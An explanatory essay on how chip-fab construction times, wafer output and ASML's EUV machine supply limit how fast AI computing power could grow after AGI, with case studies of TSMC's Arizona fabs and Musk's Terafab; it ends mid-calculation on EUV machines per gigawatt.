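# Chip factory and lithography lead times as limits on computing growth after AGI

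## What has to be built before computing power can grow

AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models. Factories called fabs make them on discs of silicon, using machines that coat, print and etch the silicon one layer at a time. The world's AI computing power depends on how many chips the fabs make and how much computing each chip can do. People still do much of the work of designing chips and building and running fabs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all human cognitive work, would make a large part of that labour almost free. How soon could the world then make ten times as many AI chips?

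*The AI industrial explosion*, a series of essays on growth in an automated economy, argues that once machines do the labour, the economy can grow no faster than its physical capital can reproduce itself. The capital needed to make chips is unusual and fairly specific, and the easiest way to see what it includes is to follow one chip through production.

### From bare wafer to finished chip

The top versions of Blackwell, a generation of AI processors from the American chip designer NVIDIA, hold two large compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, according to I-Connect007. A die is one rectangle of silicon cut from a disc.

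Silicon wafers start as sand. A furnace melts the sand, a seed crystal pulls a rotating rod up to 30 centimetres wide from the melt, and saws cut the rod into thin wafers, according to imec's *How are microchips made?*. Wafer making is a separate, specialised industry, and five firms supply about 90 per cent of wafers.

A fab builds a chip in dozens of layers, repeating a sequence of steps for each one. Li (2023) describes the sequence in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. One tool deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and the light changes the resist wherever it lands. Developing washes away part of the resist, gases or chemical baths etch the film underneath, and a beam of ions may then tune how well the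 exposed silicon conducts. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, puts the total at 400 to 1,400 steps, with hundreds of material inputs and more than 50 types of equipment. Every wafer has to pass through every kind of tool its recipe calls for, so the scarcest kind limits the output of the whole fab.

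Lithography determines how small the features on a chip can be. The machine is essentially a projector. Its optics shrink the pattern onto the wafer, then it shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Fabs use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers, and can use older, more widely available deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the others. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print leading-edge logic. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives this concentration the highest rating on its scale.

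Engineers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres. The number once referred to the size of a transistor's gate, but BCG and SIA note that it no longer does, so "3-nanometre" is best read as a label. The most advanced nodes in 2026 are 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. TSMC of Taiwan makes Blackwell on a slightly older process, a 5-nanometre variant that it markets as 4-nanometre. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs and has roughly 90 per cent of the world's advanced capacity.

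According to Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte, as reported by Semiconductor Digest, a large fab has about 40,000 square metres of cleanroom holding some 2,000 process tools, each with around 50 connections for gases, liquids, power and exhaust. He puts the total cost above $20 billion, of which the facility accounts for $4–6 billion and the equipment inside for most of the rest. The building still has to come first because the tools need clean air. A cubic metre of city air contains about 35 million particles half a micron across or larger, and BCG and SIA give the permitted number in a cleanroom as zero. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) identifies limited cleanroom space as the reason TSMC cannot simply add 3-nanometre capacity when customers ask for it.

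Lead time is the time from a decision or an order to usable output. Two accurate figures for the same fab can differ by years if they are measured from or to different events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years as the typical time to build a fab. Blaschitz counts from permitting and design to the start of wafer production, before the fab has finished any chips.

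The first finished wafers may also have a low yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Yield for advanced dies is typically between 50 and 85 per cent and falls as dies get larger, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A wafer with room for 60 large dies gives 30 working dies at 50 per cent yield and 51 at 85 per cent, which is 70 per cent more output from the same building and tools. The ramp is the period in which a new fab or process climbs from first wafers to its planned volume and yield. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists tens of billions of dollars and specialised, hard-to-replicate know-how among the things a fab needs to reach a workable yield. It is unclear how much of that know-how AGI could supply immediately. Some of it is reasoning, which AGI would have in abundance, but engineers get some of it only by running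 wafers and measuring the results, and each wafer takes a long time to make.

The wafer cycle time, which is how long a wafer takes to pass through all its steps, averages about 12 weeks across the industry and reaches 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to BCG and SIA. Testing the dies and sawing the wafer apart takes another one to four weeks. The good dies then go to advanced packaging, which joins them to the HBM stacks in one unit. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method, together with final assembly and test. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory in separate factories, and it has to be on hand before packaging can start. If packaging fails, the processor dies and memory already attached are scrapped too.

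In total, this takes 23 to 32 weeks from bare wafer to finished processor. Even an existing fab with trained staff and idle tools therefore needs more than five months to deliver one extra AI chip. Shipping can add a little more time. TSMC's fab in Phoenix produced the first U.S.-made wafer for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, but wafers from there still had to travel to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging.

### The stock of chips and the yearly output

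"Compute" can mean the compute stock, which is all the AI computing power installed at a given date, or compute production, which is the amount added in a year. The two can grow at very different rates. If a world has 5 AI chips and a single fab that makes 10 a year and never expands, its stock triples to 15 in the first year while its production stays at 10 a year.

| Year | Chips made in the year | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
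|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 200% |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 67% |
| 3 | 10 | 35 | 40% |
| 4 | 10 | 45 | 29% |

The stock triples in the first year, from 5 chips to 15, and reaches nine times its starting level after four years, all without new factories. Its percentage growth slows every year because the factories add the same 10 chips to a larger stock. Doubling from 15 chips takes a year and a half, the next doubling takes three years, and the one after that takes six.

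The real numbers for 2025 resemble the first row. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of that year at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. (The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak speed on paper with the H100's, which is a rough guide to their actual performance.) About 13 million of the 20 million were therefore added during 2025. Production did grow that year, to 2.7 times its 2024 level, but if it had then stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still have grown by two thirds in 2026 and by 40 per cent in 2027. Fast growth in AI compute is therefore weak evidence that factories are expanding fast.

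Chips also wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reasonably does not subtract retired chips, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the total. That will be true only while sales grow quickly. In the imaginary world, if each chip lasted six years, the stock would level off at 60, and from then on all of the fab's output would replace worn-out chips.

Chips that companies have bought are also not always running, because they take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were.

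A single company can also expand by taking a larger share of existing chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one AI company may own between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. A company with a share of that size can increase its computing power faster than the world total grows for some years by buying or renting chips from others, but this does not add to the world total.

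### Wafers, share and computing power per wafer

For yearly production there is a simple identity:

**compute produced in a year = leading-edge wafers × share given to AI × working computing power per wafer**

"Working" is there because of yield: dies that fail the test add nothing.

Epoch AI estimates that the relevant supply in 2025 was 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, counting all wafers from 3 to 5 nanometres because that year's AI chips came from those nodes. The four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 per cent of it, or some 400,000 wafers; in a second estimate, the group puts the share nearer 10 per cent. Dividing the 13 million H100-equivalents by 400,000 wafers gives a little over 30 per wafer. This figure is approximate, since the world total includes chips from other designers and the periods do not quite match, but it is good enough to reason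 with.

Only the number of wafers depends directly on construction and tooling. A manufacturer can get more wafers from existing lines, and Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC doing so, even moving some process layers to other fabs to free up 3-nanometre capacity. But making ten times as many wafers requires new cleanrooms with new tools.

The share given to AI can change much faster, because changing it takes a commercial decision rather than new construction. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers that smartphones take in 2026 over to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more of NVIDIA's Rubin processors, the generation after Blackwell, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. But the share can't exceed 100 per cent, so from 12 per cent it can grow only by a factor of about eight. There is much less room on the 3-nanometre node alone. Chiam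 and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 per cent of that node's output in 2026, counting the host processors and networking chips that go with the accelerators, so giving AI every remaining wafer would multiply its supply from that node by about 1.7.

Even the factor of eight is available only on paper. The same four designers consumed over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025. Eight times as many processor dies would have sat in storage for want of memory to attach and packaging lines to attach it. The identity counts logic wafers alone, and memory and packaging each set a ceiling of their own. Actual production follows whichever of the three is lowest. (Chiam and colleagues add that capacity freed from phones would run into exactly this problem.)

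Computing power per wafer can rise without a new fab if designers get more operations out of the same silicon or if yield improves. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its later Blackwell generation have different designs but use closely related TSMC processes. Moving to a finer node also raises computing power per wafer, but it requires new tools. Chip design is mostly cognitive work, so it is probably what AGI would speed up first, though each new design would still spend 23 to 32 weeks in fabrication.

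Computing power could therefore grow tenfold without a tenfold increase in fabs. Doubling wafer output, raising AI's share of wafers from 12 to 30 per cent and doubling the computing power per wafer would together be enough, provided that memory and packaging keep up. The next tenfold increase would be harder, because AI's share could rise only another 3.3 times before reaching 100 per cent, and the rest would have to come from better designs and more wafers.

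### When output starts, how fast it grows, where it stops

The question "How soon could the world make ten times as many?" combines three questions that have different answers: how soon the first extra output arrives, how fast output can grow after that, and where growth stops.

It helps to put numbers on the difference. Suppose one economy gets no additional chips for three years, because it is building, and after that doubles its output every year. Another starts expanding at once but needs three years for each doubling. At the three-year mark the second is ahead, with twice its original output against no change at all in the first. The first overtakes it after four and a half years and reaches ten times its starting output after about 6.3 years, when the second still has more than three and a half years to go. Someone who knew only the initial delay would have picked the wrong winner.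 (Whether a long construction time also holds down the later growth rate, by slowing each round of reinvestment, is a separate matter that growth models have to settle.)

People arguing about AGI and industry often answer one of these questions with evidence about another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more careful. It estimates how fast a robot population could grow at first, explicitly assuming that factory construction time is not a bottleneck. It discusses peak rates separately, using biological examples such as duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. Duckweed is fair evidence of how fast self-copying machinery can grow, but not of when the next fab will ship wafers.

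How far computing power can grow depends on limits that building faster cannot remove. Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* treats raw-material scarcity and thermodynamic limits separately from the growth rate. AI cannot use more than 100% of the wafers produced, but the maximum number of wafers that could be produced is much harder to state, since it would depend on materials, energy and heat. Taking ten years to build a fab instead of three would delay reaching that maximum without lowering it.

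## TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Taiwan: how long construction takes

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. In Taiwan, the same process takes roughly two years. The tools and manufacturing recipes are much the same in both places, so most of the gap must come from construction methods and regulations. AI and robots might change both, so the comparison is useful for estimating how much time automated construction could save.

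### From empty land to first wafers

A fab needs a large, vibration-free site with about five million gallons of water a day and enough steady power for 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also needs skilled workers, suppliers, an airport and good roads close by. The chipmaker then needs permits for the building and for many of the gases and chemicals it will use inside.

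Construction can start before all permits and design work are finished. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces a table from the fab builder Exyte in which permits and design take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 months in the United States. Construction starts in month 6 in Taiwan and month 14 in the United States. In Taiwan, crews most likely break ground as soon as they have the first permits, while engineers keep designing the rest for up to seven more months.

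A large fab takes 785,000 cubic yards of concrete (about 600,000 cubic metres) and 83,000 tons of steel, according to Exyte figures in Semiconductor Digest. Lithography machines have to align each layer of a chip with the one below to within a few nanometres. Vibration from a passing truck could spoil that alignment, so the cleanroom stands on a thick slab that hardly vibrates. Holes in the slab let air flow down and pipes and cables come up from a lower level that holds the pumps. Builders can't raise the frame until the concrete beneath it is strong enough, and they can't start on the cleanroom until walls and a roof keep out rain and dust.

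The plants that purify water, supply gases and treat waste are mostly separate structures, so other crews can build them at the same time as the main building. Once the main building's shell is closed, fitters hang air filters across the ceiling, lay a perforated floor and seal the room. They then run the fans until the particle count, temperature and humidity settle within their limits.

Crews then install the tools. A single EUV machine ships in 40 freight containers, according to an ASML figure that VerWey quotes. A large fab's 2,000 tools need about 100,000 connections in total, so crews would have to complete about 550 a day to finish in six months. Crews can start in one part of the cleanroom while fitters are still working on another, if a barrier keeps the dust out.

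Engineers qualify each tool by running test wafers through it until the results meet the specification. They can do this with the first tools to arrive while others are still in crates. But the first full wafer can't start until every kind of tool has arrived, and it then spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab. The foundations, frame, closed shell, clean air, tools and test wafers each depend on the step before, so if the cleanroom is late, adding workers to the water plant won't open the fab any sooner.

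### Building the Arizona site

TSMC had four buildings under way or in use at its Phoenix site by the end of 2026.

| Building | Construction under way | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4-nanometre) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Last quarter of 2024 |
| Second (3-nanometre) | December 2022 | Last quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | By January 2026 | September 2027 (planned) | After 2027 |
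| Fourth | Site preparation by July 2026 | | |

TSMC's first Arizona building took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. It received its first tools after only 20 months, and installing the tools and getting them to work took roughly two more years. The American president attended a ceremony for the first delivery, so the building may have been less ready than the date suggests. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, postponed production from 2024 to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers skilled in installing fab equipment. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes five years of construction, but that covers the whole site up to July 2026.

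TSMC first planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, then delayed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. TSMC had finished construction by April, according to Focus Taiwan. In mid-October its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that crews were moving tools in and that production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan (UDN, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*).

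The second Arizona building will take more than four and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, which is no faster than the first. Some of that time was TSMC's choice, since in early 2024 it was still deciding which process to put in the building and said that the schedule depended partly on American subsidies. The time from installing the first tools to production is better evidence of learning, because by then TSMC had strong reasons to hurry. That step took about two years in the first building and should take a year at most in the second, if TSMC keeps to its plan.

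The tools arrived about six months after construction ended in April. Either much of the cleanroom and pipe work remained when construction was declared complete, or the tools weren't available sooner. A fab announced as finished may therefore still be months away from receiving its tools.

Focus Taiwan reported in January that tools would go into the third building later in 2026, but Chen's July article gives September 2027. The later report is probably more accurate, and it implies at least 20 months from the start of construction to the first tools, which is no faster than the first building. TSMC was applying for a permit for the fourth building in January and had started preparing the site by July. It has since promised an extra $100 billion for Arizona, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

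TSMC's newest plans for Taiwan are much faster. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre fab in the southern city of Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). This schedule is a target, and TSMC may have started work before announcing the fab. The fab will also join an existing cluster where TSMC has suppliers and trained staff, so the schedule is better evidence of how fast an experienced company can expand a site it already runs than of how fast anyone could build on empty land.

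TSMC also builds many plants at once. Wei counted nearly 25 projects under way around the world, and the company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad. How many fabs a company can start in the same year depends on money, crews and tools, not on the two-year construction time.

### The record of 635 fabs

One company's two locations make a small sample. VerWey used an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or just under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas averaged 736 days. (People sometimes quote this as the American figure, and most of those fabs were in the United States, but VerWey gives separate numbers for the country alone: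 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s.)

Exyte estimates about 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States. The Taiwan estimate is shorter than CSET's average and the American one is much longer, but this may not reflect a change in construction speed, because the two sets measure different things. Exyte counts from permits and design, which CSET leaves out, until the fab can start making wafers. CSET counts until the production date in the database. Exyte's estimates describe the large fabs it builds now, while CSET's averages cover three decades of fabs, many of them small and simple by today's standards.

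Taking permits and design out of Exyte's figures brings the two closer together.

| Place | VerWey: construction start to production, 1990–2020 | Exyte, in Tom's Hardware: construction only | Exyte: with permits and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 months (all the Americas); 30 months (US, 2010s) | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 23 months (with the Middle East) | 24 months | 34 months |
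| South-East Asia | 26 months | 16 months (Singapore and Malaysia) | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 13 months | 19 months |

CSET's and Exyte's figures agree poorly for Asia but closely for Europe and America, though partly by luck, since American fabs of the 2010s took six months longer than Exyte's figure. South-East Asia is the slowest region in CSET's data and the second fastest in Exyte's. Exyte's 13 months for Taiwan may describe a very good project more than a typical one, since Exyte's Blaschitz illustrated his talk with a very large Taiwanese fab that took about 20 months. In VerWey's data, the few Taiwanese fabs able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month took 731 days on average. Two years from groundbreaking to production is a safer estimate for Taiwan than one year.

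### Where the extra time goes

Exyte's table splits the 19-month gap between Taiwan and the United States into eight months before construction starts and 11 months during it.

Regulation explains much of the first part. American builders have to satisfy local, state and federal authorities, and VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that called the process slow and unpredictable. Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental review, but builders still need state and local permits. Design also takes up some of these months, and experience matters a lot in design. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains, because the people reading them build fabs every day.

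The most obvious difference during construction is working hours, since Taiwanese crews build around the clock and American crews mostly do not. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 35 million hours, finishing in 13 months of day-and-night construction requires about 3,700 people on site at any time. Finishing in 24 months at 50 hours a week requires about 6,700 people in the same space. A shortage of workers with specific skills can also cause delays. TSMC's first Arizona fab was held up by a lack of people who could connect tools, which the company could not solve by hiring more people to pour concrete.

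The effect of practice on a whole country's construction times is harder to measure. As the number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, the average construction time rose by 38 per cent. In China, the number of new fabs rose from 75 in the 2000s to 95 in the 2010s, and the average fell from 747 days to 675. Both trends are consistent with builders getting faster with practice. But Taiwan built about the same number of fabs in each decade while its average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, so something else must also have affected construction times. The growing size and complexity of fabs is an obvious candidate. The second Arizona building is more direct evidence of the effect of practice, because the company and the site stayed the same.

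Equipment causes a delay only when it takes longer to arrive than the building takes to finish. A company that orders its tools at groundbreaking has a year or more before the building is ready for them. Most kinds of tool can arrive in that time, but ASML has a long queue of customers for its EUV machines, and faster construction does not shorten the wait.

The remaining waits are for physical processes, which crews can't speed up by working all night. Concrete keeps gaining strength for weeks, and engineers typically test it at 28 days, although crews can usually build on it earlier. The air in a cleanroom needs time to settle, and vacuum tools have to pump down and warm up before anyone can calibrate them. Each wait is short compared with two years, but they add up because several must happen one after another.

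### What robot crews could save

An American project could halve its total time, from 38 months to 19, without robots, by matching what people in Taiwan already do. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, so robots would save little time there just by working without sleep. To save more, they would have to work faster than people, work in larger numbers without getting in each other's way, or make fewer mistakes.

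Exyte's construction times allow a rough estimate. Suppose that an American site works 50 hours out of the 168 in a week, a Taiwanese site works all 168, and nothing else differs between them. Call the months of American construction that shrink with longer hours *W*, and the months that don't *F*. Since 50 is about 30 per cent of 168:

*W* + *F* = 24 and 0.3*W* + *F* = 13

This gives a *W* of about 16 months and an *F* of about 8. Taiwan's 13 months would then be about five months of work that goes faster with more working hours and about eight months that don't. Those eight months include waits for concrete and cleanrooms. They also include deliveries and jobs that have to happen in sequence, some of which good planning could shorten.

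If robots did the five months of work in half the time and nothing else changed, construction would take about 11 months. If they also halved the other eight months, it would take between six and seven. Robot crews might therefore get from groundbreaking to a fab that can start wafers in roughly 6 to 11 months, compared with 13 in Taiwan and 24 in the United States on Exyte's figures. This estimate is based on two data points and a guess about working hours, and it could easily be wrong by several months. Taiwan's greater experience probably explains part of the difference attributed here to working hours, which would make the time that longer hours can't shorten more than eight months and the saving smaller. Prefabrication would increase the saving, because concrete sections cast in factories could cure before anyone needed them on site.

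In Taiwan, permits and design add six months to the construction time. AI could probably do the design in days or weeks. Blaschitz already recommends a modest version of this, in which engineers test a digital model of the fab to find faults before construction. The time for permits, however, depends on what governments decide to allow.

The estimate also assumes that the tools are ready and that robots can do delicate pipe and cable work in tight spaces. Robots in 2026 mostly cannot do this work. In October, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the humanoid robot Optimus, called the robot's hands a very hard engineering problem, which he hoped to solve by the end of 2027, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026).

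### Terafab

Musk's Terafab is the most ambitious attempt to build faster and bigger with the means available in 2026. He announced it in March as a joint venture between SpaceX and Tesla that would make processors and memory and package them in one complex in Texas. The goal is to make enough AI chips each year to draw one terawatt (a thousand gigawatts) of power. OKDiario's *Elon Musk empieza a construir la fábrica de chips más grande* translates that into a million wafers a month. Twelve million wafers a year would be about three and a half times the world's 2025 output at 3 to 5 nanometres.

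Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that a May filing mentioned $55 billion, and possibly $119 billion, for SpaceX and Tesla's planned factory. The first phase, which the governor of Texas announced in August, comes to just over $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant, according to BIC Magazine's *SpaceX announces expansion in Grimes County*. One large leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, so that amount would not pay for a complete one. Musk has said that spending on equipment alone will reach at least tens of billions by early 2028.

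Terafab has two sites at very different stages. SpaceX broke ground in April on a research fab beside Tesla's factory in Austin, and Musk confirmed in July that Tesla had ordered equipment for it (Chen 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab*). Musk hopes to have a working test chip there in May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after groundbreaking. The chip would be a simple memory circuit of the kind manufacturers use to tune a new process.

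The main complex is in Grimes County, north-west of Houston, and reports conflict about whether construction has begun. OKDiario dates the first earthworks to 6 August. Xataka's *Elon Musk acaba de empezar a construir el edificio más grande* cites a construction-data firm that counted Terafab as the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October. Local officials describe an earlier stage. In December, KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County* reported, despite its headline, that the county was still reviewing permits and that a construction window had opened on 1 December and would run to the end of 2028. SpaceX applied for an on-site concrete plant only in late November, so although crews may well have moved earth since August, they can hardly have poured much of the foundations.

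Musk is targeting volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. That is 19 to 25 months after December 2026. At Exyte's American pace of 24 months, a fab started in December would be ready for its first wafers at the end of 2028 and would finish them the following spring. If the count starts in August instead, the first wafers would be finished at the very end of 2028, leaving no time to raise output. To meet the target, two companies that have never run a leading-edge fab would have to build one in Texas at close to the pace Exyte gives for Taiwan.

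Even if Terafab is built quickly, it will still need tools and a working manufacturing process. When an analyst asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly. As for the process, Terafab's companies have not explained what Intel, which joined the project in April, will contribute. TSMC could supply a process and has held talks, but Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* reports that Wei insists that TSMC run any plant it takes part in, while Musk says his companies will build and run the fab themselves.

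## ASML's EUV machines: how fast lithography supply can grow

Terafab and every other planned leading-edge fab need EUV machines from ASML, which shipped 44 of its standard model in 2025 and expected to ship about 65 in 2026. A fab can use each machine for about ten years, so each year's shipments add to a worldwide fleet of several hundred. The number of wafers this fleet can print in a year limits how many AI chips can be made. ASML can raise the limit by building more machines or by making each one faster.

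### Inside the machine

An EUV machine has four main parts: a light source, a set of mirrors, a reticle stage that holds the mask (also called a reticle), and a stage that holds the wafer. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how they work in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

The light source releases a stream of tin droplets, and a laser hits each one three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third is strong enough to make the tin give off EUV light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, builds the source.

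Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses in older machines. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine. The German company Zeiss makes them by coating a precisely curved surface with many extremely thin layers that each reflect a little of the light. A slight error in the curve or a flaw in the layers ruins the image.

The light bounces off the mask, picks up the circuit pattern and carries it to the wafer. The machine prints one rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, sweeping the mask and the wafer in opposite directions. A wafer holds about 80 rectangles, so at ASML's advertised speed of 230 wafers an hour, the machine has less than a fifth of a second for each one, including the time to swap wafers. Patel says the stages that carry the mask and the wafer accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. They also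 have to be extremely accurate, because the errors of the separate parts add up and the total misalignment between layers must stay within about three nanometres. The mask stage comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe.

More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the machine, by Patel's account, if one includes the suppliers of ASML's suppliers.

### From order to first wafer

Chipmakers wait more than a year for delivery of ASML's advanced machines, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a wait of 18 months to two years for chipmaking equipment in general.

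ASML's own assembly takes less than half of that time. Until recently, it took about 22 weeks from the start of work in ASML's clean rooms to shipping, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. That leaves at least seven months before assembly begins, and more than a year if the wait is 18 months. Suppliers make the parts during this time, but part of the delay is queueing. By July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all its 2027 output, so a customer who ordered then would most likely have waited until 2028 even if every part had been in stock.

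The mirrors are probably the slowest parts to make. Zeiss has to shape, coat and measure each one to an accuracy that few other products need, and a flaw found late can mean starting again. Each machine has 18 mirrors, so ASML's 2026 output needs about 1,200, which Patel considers too few for anything like mass production. He calls the work artisanal. ASML also has to settle the optics far in advance. For example, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that ASML would stop building an older model, the 3600D, once it had used up the Zeiss optics made for it, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

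A part that takes a long time to make does not necessarily limit yearly output. If Zeiss starts enough mirrors early enough, they arrive on time. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Zeiss and the rest of the supply chain were not the limiting factor (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026). The long lead time matters more when ASML changes its plans, because it can't suddenly double its output if Zeiss hasn't already started the extra mirrors.

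ASML assembles and tests each machine near Eindhoven in the Netherlands. The machine is too large to ship whole, so engineers take it apart and load it onto several planes. At the fab, another team reassembles it and repeats the tests. Patel says all this takes "many, many months", so a machine that left the Netherlands in December would print few saleable wafers before the following summer.

Dassen wants to cut the 22 weeks in the clean room to 15 or 16. ASML will do less testing before shipping, which he says customers accept, and will give production the clean-room space that research and development now uses. For a single customer this saves six or seven weeks out of a wait of 18 months or more. The gain in ASML's output is much larger, because each space in the clean room becomes free sooner:

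**machines in the clean room at once = machines built in a year × weeks each one spends there ÷ 52**

Building 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each takes about 28 spaces. Building 110 a year at 15 or 16 weeks each takes about 33. ASML could therefore raise output by almost 70 per cent with about five more spaces. This fits with what Fouquet told analysts in July, when he said that ASML could reach 110 a year in its existing clean rooms. (Some of the time saved may already have helped ASML reach 65, in which case it would need a few more spaces than this.)

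### Shipments and plans

ASML sells standard EUV machines, called low-NA, and newer, more expensive High-NA machines that print finer detail. The table covers only low-NA machines.

| Year | Low-NA machines | Increase on the year before | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | 48% | Nearly complete |
| 2027 | About 85 | 30% | Planned |
| 2028 | About 110 | 30% | Intended, with more under study |

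The 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Other counts for that year go up to 48, probably because they include High-NA machines. ASML recorded revenue from one High-NA machine in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) and from two more in the fourth, which accounts for three of the four extra machines.

ASML raised its production plans for low-NA EUV machines during 2026. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July, it expected to make about 65 in 2026. ASML (2026) then planned to make 30 per cent more in 2027, or about 85, and was "investigating" a further 30 per cent increase on the 2027 figure for 2028, which would bring that year's output to about 110.

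Some percentages in ASML's announcements are easy to misread. In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of its October results interview, Fouquet says that 65 machines is more than 50 per cent above the year before, but the increase from 44 is 48 per cent. Dassen says in the same interview that the EUV business will grow by over 45 per cent, meaning its revenue. According to TNW's headline, ASML is building its machines 30 per cent faster, but the 30 per cent is the planned increase in yearly capacity.

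A 3-nanometre wafer also needs about 50 layers of DUV lithography, so a fab with plenty of EUV machines could still run short of the older DUV machines. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines, which print the finer DUV layers, in 2026. It plans the same two 30 per cent increases for them.

On 14 October 2026, Fouquet said in a statement that ASML's planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand" of its customers (reproduced in Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). In July, Dassen had described 85 machines in 2027 as the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could produce, but by October demand had exceeded that level.

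ASML is studying whether it can build perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, which would bring the total to about 122. To go beyond that, it needs more room. It began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, but the first phase will not open until 2029. That phase will take about as long to build as a customer's fab in the United States.

TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, according to Khaleej Times. It may have secured its machines early, in which case a shortage would fall mainly on later buyers such as Terafab.

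### How many machines a gigawatt takes

AI companies often measure their plans in gigawatts, based on the power their data centres would draw. Patel worked out how many EUV machines it takes to make one gigawatt of AI chips a year, using NVIDIA's Rubin processors as an example.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, so these wafers need 1.1 million passes. He puts the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million passes, which implies an average of about five for each 5-nanometre or memory wafer.

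He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year:

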